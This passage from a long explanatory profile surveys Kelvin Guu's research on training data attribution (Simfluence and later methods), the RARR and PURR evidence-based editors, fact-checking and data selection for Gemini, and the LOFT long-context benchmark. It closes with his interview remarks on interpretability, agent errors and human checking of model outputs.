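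Guu, Albert Webson and Tolga Bolukbasi led the project, with Ellie Pavlick, Lucas Dixon and Ian Tenney. They replaced the scores with a simulator of the training run. From a curriculum (the list of examples used at each step) and the test example's loss before training, it predicts that loss after every step. A developer could then estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, changing the order or repeating one example ten times.

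Their simulator computes each loss from the previous one:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\, L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \qquad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i .$$

Here $c_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$. Every training example $i$ has two numbers, $A_i$ for its multiplicative effect on the loss and $B_i$ for its additive effect. With one example per step, $A_i = 1$ and $B_i = 0$ would mean the example had no effect. In a batch of four, the $A$ values add up, so an example with no effect would have an $A$ of about a quarter.

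Suppose the loss starts at 80 and each step uses one example. Example 1 halves the loss ($A_1 = 0.5$, $B_1 = 0$), and example 2 multiplies it by 0.8 and then subtracts 4 ($A_2 = 0.8$, $B_2 = -4$). In the order 1, 2, the loss goes from 80 to 40 and then to 0.8 × 40 − 4 = 28. In the order 2, 1, it goes from 80 to 60 and then to 30. Each example lowers the loss by less when it comes second, which is how the simulator represents redundancy. Example 2, for instance, lowers the loss by 20 if it comes first but by only 12 after example 1.

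The researchers estimated the two numbers from past training runs, using the loss recorded before and after each step. When each step uses one example, this means fitting a straight line for each training example, with the loss before the step on the horizontal axis and the loss after it on the vertical axis. If example 2 once took the loss from 80 to 60 and another time from 40 to 28, the slope is (60 − 28)/(80 − 40) = 0.8 and the intercept is −4. Fitting a line requires at least two such steps, but real losses are noisy, so the researchers used about 20 to 50 per example and added a penalty that discourages large values of $A$ and $B$.

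Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 gives the older methods. The best $B_i$ is then the average change in loss at the steps that used example $i$, which is the ideal form of TracIn apart from sign and scale. In the example above, the averages are −35 for example 1 and −16 for example 2, so the prediction is 80 − 35 − 16 = 29 in either order. TracIn-CP has the same additive form but estimates the changes from gradients instead of measuring them. Influence functions also estimate changes from gradients, but they use one imaginary step from the final model and include the Hessian.

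### How well the simulator worked

Guu and his co-authors tested this on fine-tuning. They ran training 32 times for each combination of task, model and tuning method, using 20 runs to fit the simulator, two to set the strength of the penalty and ten to test the simulator. On COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible continuation, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, each run used a different random sample of 64 examples from a pool of 100. The main comparison used T0, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, and a tuning method that changes only a small part of the model.

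The table shows each method's average squared error over all steps (lower is better) and how well it ranked the test examples by final loss (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance).

| Method | COPA error | COPA rank correlation | RTE error | RTE rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP, 10 checkpoints | 5.873 | 0.448 | 3.317 | 0.040 |
| TracIn-CP, all steps | 5.792 | 0.469 | 3.733 | 0.034 |
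| Simulator, additive part only | 2.506 | 0.786 | 3.096 | 0.543 |
| Simulator, multiplicative part only | 1.557 | 0.763 | 5.818 | 0.599 |
| Full simulator | 1.503 | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.887 |

The full simulator predicted much better than TracIn-CP, even though the researchers had used the true losses to rescale TracIn-CP's predictions in its favour. But most of the improvement in rank correlation came from measuring real changes in loss instead of estimating them from gradients. On COPA this step raised the correlation from 0.469 to 0.786, and allowing for multiplicative effects added another 0.1. On RTE the same two steps added about 0.51 and 0.34.

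The results were weaker when training changed all of the model's parameters. For T0, the correlation was 0.628 on COPA and 0.813 on RTE. For a version of T5 without instruction tuning, it was 0.565 on COPA, 0.399 on RTE and 0.383 on Winogrande, a larger test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On COPA with T5, the multiplicative part alone did better than the full simulator, at 0.672. The researchers could not explain these differences.

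These scores also don't show directly whether the simulator credits the right training examples. All the COPA and RTE runs drew on the same pools of 100, so some test examples probably ended with a low loss almost every time. A forecast that just repeated each test example's average from earlier runs might also have ranked the test examples well. Guu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

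The method needs repeated training runs and a separate simulator for every test example. It cannot handle training examples absent from those runs. It also misses cases where a model learns something only from two examples together, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe". Nobody tested it on pre-training, where a single run can take months, so it could not have settled Guu's question about GPT-3 and lists.

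### Guu's reasons for doing this

In May 2023, Guu told No Priors that Simfluence was "very early work" and gave two reasons why attribution matters. The first was that developers who know which training data is valuable can get more of it. The second was to understand what language models are capable of. He had been impressed by a model that simulated a Linux terminal and by others that drew pictures in code. When models did such things, he said, people wondered whether the training set contained something similar that they couldn't find. Without a way to track that down, he argued, one cannot know whether models generalise or are "just kind of cleverly patching together what they know".

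If the training data is public, a search engine can answer part of that question. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the training data of a family of small open models for answers to 3,610 real Google queries, using BM25 to find matches and a language model to check them. They found answers to 66.2% of the queries. This shows what a model could have learned from its data, but not which documents it did learn from.

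### Later research

Others took the work further, including three of Guu's Simfluence co-authors, but Guu is not an author of the main follow-up papers. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from a group led by Yekun Chai at Baidu, built directly on Simfluence. The group replaced the separate numbers for each example with numbers computed from embeddings of the training and test texts, an idea proposed in the Simfluence paper. Their simulator, GPTfluence, can therefore handle unseen examples. They tested it on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, partly with the FLAN datasets. For the largest model, the average rank correlation under instruction tuning was 0.981, against 0.880 for Simfluence. When they fine-tuned on single tasks, the results were almost the same, 0.933 against 0.931. Both simulators still have to learn from repeated training runs.

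Chang and colleagues, who included Bolukbasi, Dixon and Tenney, thought simulation impractical for pre-training and returned to gradients. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradients, scales them all to the same length and gives less weight to components shared by every query in a task. They used it to search all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. The passages contained about 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and their compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

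BM25 was still much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 68.7 against 33.8. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, while BM25's passages raised it by only 0.83. Many influential passages support an answer without stating it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, for example, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam.

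This affects how to interpret the 2022 result, because FTRACE-TREX counted a sentence as a true proponent only if it stated the fact. BM25 may have scored highest partly because it was good at finding such sentences, whether or not they had taught the model anything. But the extra training step is an imperfect test, because it measures what a passage would teach the finished model now, and because gradient methods are designed to predict the effect of such a step.

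The most accurate predictions have come from calculating the effect of each example through the entire training run. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom set out to predict how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. They give every training example a weight of 1 and compute how the final result would respond to a tiny change in each weight. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this predicts the effect of removing training data almost perfectly. But each query takes about as much computation as a training run, so the method is hard to use for thousands of queries.

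MAGIC is also additive, so its prediction for removing a group of examples is the sum of its predictions for removing each one. Its success suggests that much of the error in influence functions and TracIn came from crude estimates of what happens in training rather than from adding up scores. The Simfluence results, in which measured losses helped more than the multiplicative term, support the same interpretation. An additive method can still be inaccurate when changes to the data are too large for a linear approximation, or when the examples come in a different order.

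Redundancy remains a problem for methods that need less computation. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents; with 50, it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC, a way of approximating influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. Yu and colleagues traced much of the decline to averaging over each document's whole text, which dilutes the signal from the few words that carry the fact, rather than to the similar-looking failure Guu had described in 2020. The usual loss makes this dilution worse because the gradient for each word shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. A word the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore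 contributes very little, much like the saturation Akyürek and his co-authors had found.

Yu and his colleagues removed the factor $1 - p$ and kept only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes increased the share of documents found by the simplest gradient method from 1% to 100%. They then returned to FTRACE-TREX, deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. With the factor removed, deleting the sentences ranked highest by TRAK reduced the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before. With both changes, the reduction for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%.

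Which method works best depends on the task, according to results on DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions on pre-training by removing every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and training a second model without them. If only the model trained on the full data learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it. The examples that the methods picked out were relevant on average, but often did not contain the property. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

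## Fact-checking, Gemini and public remarks on safety, since 2022

While working on training data attribution, Guu also started a project on source attribution, which means linking a model's statement to an outside document that supports it. That document may be a web page that the model never saw in training. Training data attribution, by contrast, means looking for the training examples that caused the statement, even if those examples are wrong or about something else.

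Retrieval-augmented models such as REALM fetch documents before they write, but *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that such models sometimes ignore or even contradict those documents. *RARR* reverses the order by letting any model write first, then searching for evidence and correcting the text. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Guu proposed this approach, built the first prototype and started the project.

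### How RARR works

RARR carries out most of its steps by prompting PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model, with a few worked examples. One example corrects the claim that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes.

1. PaLM writes questions about everything in the text that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
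2. Google Search finds five web pages for each question. RARR cuts them into snippets of four sentences, and a smaller model picks the most relevant snippet.
3. PaLM works out what answer the text gives to the question and what answer the snippet gives, then judges whether they agree. In the example, the snippet says that the switch happens about every two hours, so they disagree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the wrong part and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". RARR rejects very large edits.

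RARR repeats the last two steps for every snippet, then attaches up to five snippets to the finished text as evidence.

The questions help because a search for the statement tends to find pages that repeat it. When Gao and colleagues searched for the claim that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated it. Searching for the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led them to a newer article, which said that South Carolina had overtaken California.

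The researchers mostly avoid calling this fact-checking, because a source can be wrong. They also count a sentence as supported if any source backs it, even if others contradict it.

### RARR's results

An editor could get a perfect score for support by replacing the text with a retrieved document. Gao and colleagues therefore used two scores. Attribution is the percentage of sentences that human raters found fully supported by the attached evidence. Preservation is zero if the raters decided that the edit had changed what the text was meant to convey. Otherwise it is

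$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\, 0\right),$$

where $\text{Lev}(x, y)$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the original text $x$ into the revised text $y$. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

The researchers compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia, and with the revision step of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. They used 150 test passages of each type.

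| Passages | System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Dialogue replies | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
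| | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

RARR's advantage is almost entirely that it preserves more of the original text. EFEC's edits left more sentences supported, but they often cut a whole passage down to one sentence. Gao and colleagues caution that the other two systems were not designed for this task.

More than half the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because RARR tends to keep claims that it cannot support. Some of these claims are too obvious for anyone to have written down, such as that video games require electricity. But when the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand, they reached full support with a preservation score of 88, so RARR was far from the best achievable result.

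Some edits made the text worse. RARR changed the network that had aired a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV because it found a page advertising reruns. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Guu had raised the same difficulty in 2020 with his example of LeBron James changing teams. In 2023 he said on No Priors that he was impressed by ROME, a method that edits a model's parameters directly. After its developers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also named it as the tallest structure there.

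### PURR, a cheaper editor

RARR took about 40 seconds to edit one statement and needed dozens of Google's specialised processors. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) replaced the prompted PaLM editor with a small version of T5 that runs on a single graphics card and takes about two seconds. Guu was the last of the five authors.

To create training data for a small editor model, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise search results into a correct statement and then corrupt it, for example by changing a date or swapping two people's roles. The small model learned to restore the correct statement from the evidence. About 6,000 examples cost roughly $250.

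PURR scored higher overall than RARR on factual answers (72.2 against 67.2), reasoning (62.3 against 59.6) and dialogue (47.7 against 42.2). These scores were computed automatically, so they are not comparable with the human ratings in the table. Chen and colleagues also examined 20 edited statements that still had little support. In 45% the search had missed the best evidence, and in 35% the questions had not covered the whole statement. The editor caused the problem in only 5%, so a better editor alone would not have helped much.

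### Bard and Gemini

By his own account, Guu has been a Principal Research Scientist and Director at Google DeepMind since 2023. He has published less in this period. As of November 2025, dblp listed five new papers by him for 2022 and three for 2024 and 2025 together. His own short descriptions are the main source of information about his work on Google's products.

In 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard a "Google it" button, which let users double-check an answer. Guu credits his team with the feature. Its purpose is close to RARR's, but he doesn't say whether Bard used RARR's method.

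He also says that he built the first fact-checking agents for Gemini, Google's later family of models, and that they became central to measuring Gemini's accuracy, to its citations and to its reward models. A reward model scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fact-checker used this way can train a model to make fewer false statements, whereas RARR corrects text after it is written. This fits Guu's 2023 remark on No Priors that developers cannot stop a model from making things up just by telling it not to, so they still need fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He has not said how much the agents improved Gemini's accuracy.

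Guu also says he developed one of the key methods used to choose Gemini's pre-training data, in a project that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, sponsored directly. He says the work advanced data ablations and scaling laws, but gives no details.

In a data ablation, researchers train one model on all the data and another without some part of it, such as the computer code, and compare the two. The experiment with lists that Guu suggested in 2020 would have been a data ablation. An ablation avoids the weakness he saw in scoring similar examples one at a time, because it measures the combined effect of all the documents removed. But it does not show which of them mattered, and each group of documents tested requires another training run.

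Since full-sized training runs are too expensive for this, researchers usually run ablations on small models and extrapolate. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training gets larger. A simple form is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $C$ became, and researchers fit $E$, $a$ and $b$ to the small runs. Suppose one dataset gives $L = 2.0 + 1.0/\sqrt{C}$ and another gives $L = 1.8 + 1.6/\sqrt{C}$. At $C = 1$ the first is better, with a loss of 3.0 against 3.4. At $C = 100$ the second is better, with 1.96 against 2.1. A developer who looked only at the smallest run would choose the wrong dataset for a large model.

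### Long inputs instead of retrieval

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once, measured in tokens. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) reports windows of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4, and up to 1.05 million for GPT-5.5. With a window that large, a user can sometimes skip retrieval and give the model every document. The user can still swap documents or add fresh ones without retraining the model, which are two of the benefits Guu saw in retrieval.

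In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well models perform when the prompt contains a whole collection of documents. Guu was the last of 19 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind. Their benchmark, LOFT, has 35 datasets, most of them in versions of up to 32,000, 128,000 and 1 million tokens. For retrieval and question answering, each collection contains the passages needed for the test questions, plus randomly chosen ones to fill the space. The prompt gives the model instructions, the numbered documents, a few solved examples and then the question. Putting the question last lets the system process the collection once and reuse the result. It also improved performance. In one set of tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score was 64% with the question at the end and 51% with it at the beginning.

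The table gives average scores at 128,000 tokens. The specialised systems are separate search tools for the retrieval tasks, retrieval followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro for question answering, and a program that turns questions into formal database queries.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding texts | 77% | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Finding images and videos | 83% | 68% | not tested | 71% |
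| Finding speech recordings | 100% | not tested | not tested | 94% |
| Answering questions from documents | 53% | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Answering questions from databases | 38% | 13% | 20% | 65% |

Gemini matched or beat the specialised systems except on databases, where questions may require calculating an average or comparing numbers. It beat retrieval on questions that require combining facts from several passages, such as those in MuSiQue (55% against 45%), but did worse when a question had many separate answers, as in QAMPARI (44% against 55%).

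These collections were small, however. The one for NaturalQuestions had 883 passages, while REALM searched 13 million. At 1 million tokens, Gemini got worse at text retrieval and question answering and fell behind the retrieval system. Gemini also took about 100 seconds per question to read that much text when it could not reuse earlier processing. When Lee and colleagues published the paper in 2025, they gave it a more modest title, *LOFT: Scalable and More Realistic Long-Context Evaluation*, and dropped from the abstract a phrase about the models' potential to "supplant existing paradigms".

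In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) re-examined LOFT's hardest question-answering dataset, which asks for lists such as action comedy films from Taiwan. They checked the reference answers by hand and concluded that at least a third of the apparent errors in the original test came from wrong or debatable reference answers. With the corrected answers, reading everything scored 0.66 and retrieving first scored 0.67, where 1 means a perfect list. The researchers then had the model give evidence and reasons for each candidate and check each one again, which raised the scores to 0.77 for reading everything and 0.83 for retrieval. They tested only Gemini 1.5 models, on 100 questions.

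Newer models are much better at finding one stated fact. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash finds it very accurately wherever it appears, even in inputs close to the model's maximum length. According to *SCOUT* (2026), leading models are nearly perfect at such tests but still struggle when the evidence is implicit or scattered. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark that requires analysing a whole collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.2 at 128,000 tokens to 50.7 at 1 million, where it was the best of three models tested. These are 2025 models, so the scores may understate what the best models can do now.

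Long inputs have therefore replaced retrieval for some small collections, but not for large ones. Even at 100 tokens each, REALM's 13 million passages would total 1.3 billion tokens, more than a thousand times GPT-5.5's context window. Researchers are still trying to train models to search within long inputs. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes BlockSearch, a small model that reads thousands of documents and outputs a four-digit code for the one that best answers a query.

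### Remarks on safety

Guu discussed safety in both podcast interviews, giving his own views rather than Google's. In 2020 he told Albrecht and Qiu that interpretability was important to him and that he wanted systems to have intermediate steps people can read and change. If a future system could make short-range plans, he said, people should ideally be able to inspect a plan before the system acts on it.

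He was also concerned about models that learn the wrong pattern. If every toothbrush review in a training set is favourable and every fruit review is unfavourable, a model trained to recognise favourable reviews may learn to tell toothbrushes from fruit instead. Guu did not expect larger models to solve this, because they can pick up even more accidental patterns.

By May 2023, developers were building agents that break a long task into smaller goals and store them in memory. Guu told No Priors that if one of these sub-goals is wrong, the agent may treat it as settled and have no way to recognise that it should go back. More prompting might help, but he thought people also rely on instincts built through experience, which agents lacked. He gave the example of an office spreadsheet, where a newcomer has to learn unwritten rules about what is acceptable.

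People often worry that an agent will do something irreversible. Guu noted that emotions such as fear help people avoid this, and that some reinforcement learning researchers had proposed an artificial "fear", in which a model learns to recognise states it cannot escape. He called the idea very speculative and said it might bring some of the problems that fear causes in people.

He was unsure how people would give a model their values. A family with its own language model might write them into the prompt, or correct the model whenever it said something wrong. He expected companies to push prompting as far as possible because it is easier for customers, and to train models in advance to follow such instructions.

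Guu also thought that people would still have to check a model's work. One could ask another model to check it, he said, "but then who's validating the validator?" Training with fact-checking agents raises the same problem. If a checker relies on a misleading page, as RARR did with the television series, reinforcement learning can train the model to repeat the checker's mistake.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tests a form of human checking in which an AI system interviews a patient and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, but leaves individual medical advice to a physician who reviews the case later. In a randomised study with 60 simulated cases, the system gave no such advice in 90% of cases, and its drafts led to better decisions than those of clinicians working under the same rules. Guu is the 24th of 35 authors, so the paper is weak evidence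 of his own views.

At the end of the 2023 interview, he told new researchers that making agents safe and tracing model behaviour to training examples were both still unsolved. He said the field ultimately had to understand how models work in order to improve "safety and predictability". He took no position in either interview on catastrophic risks from AI or on regulation.
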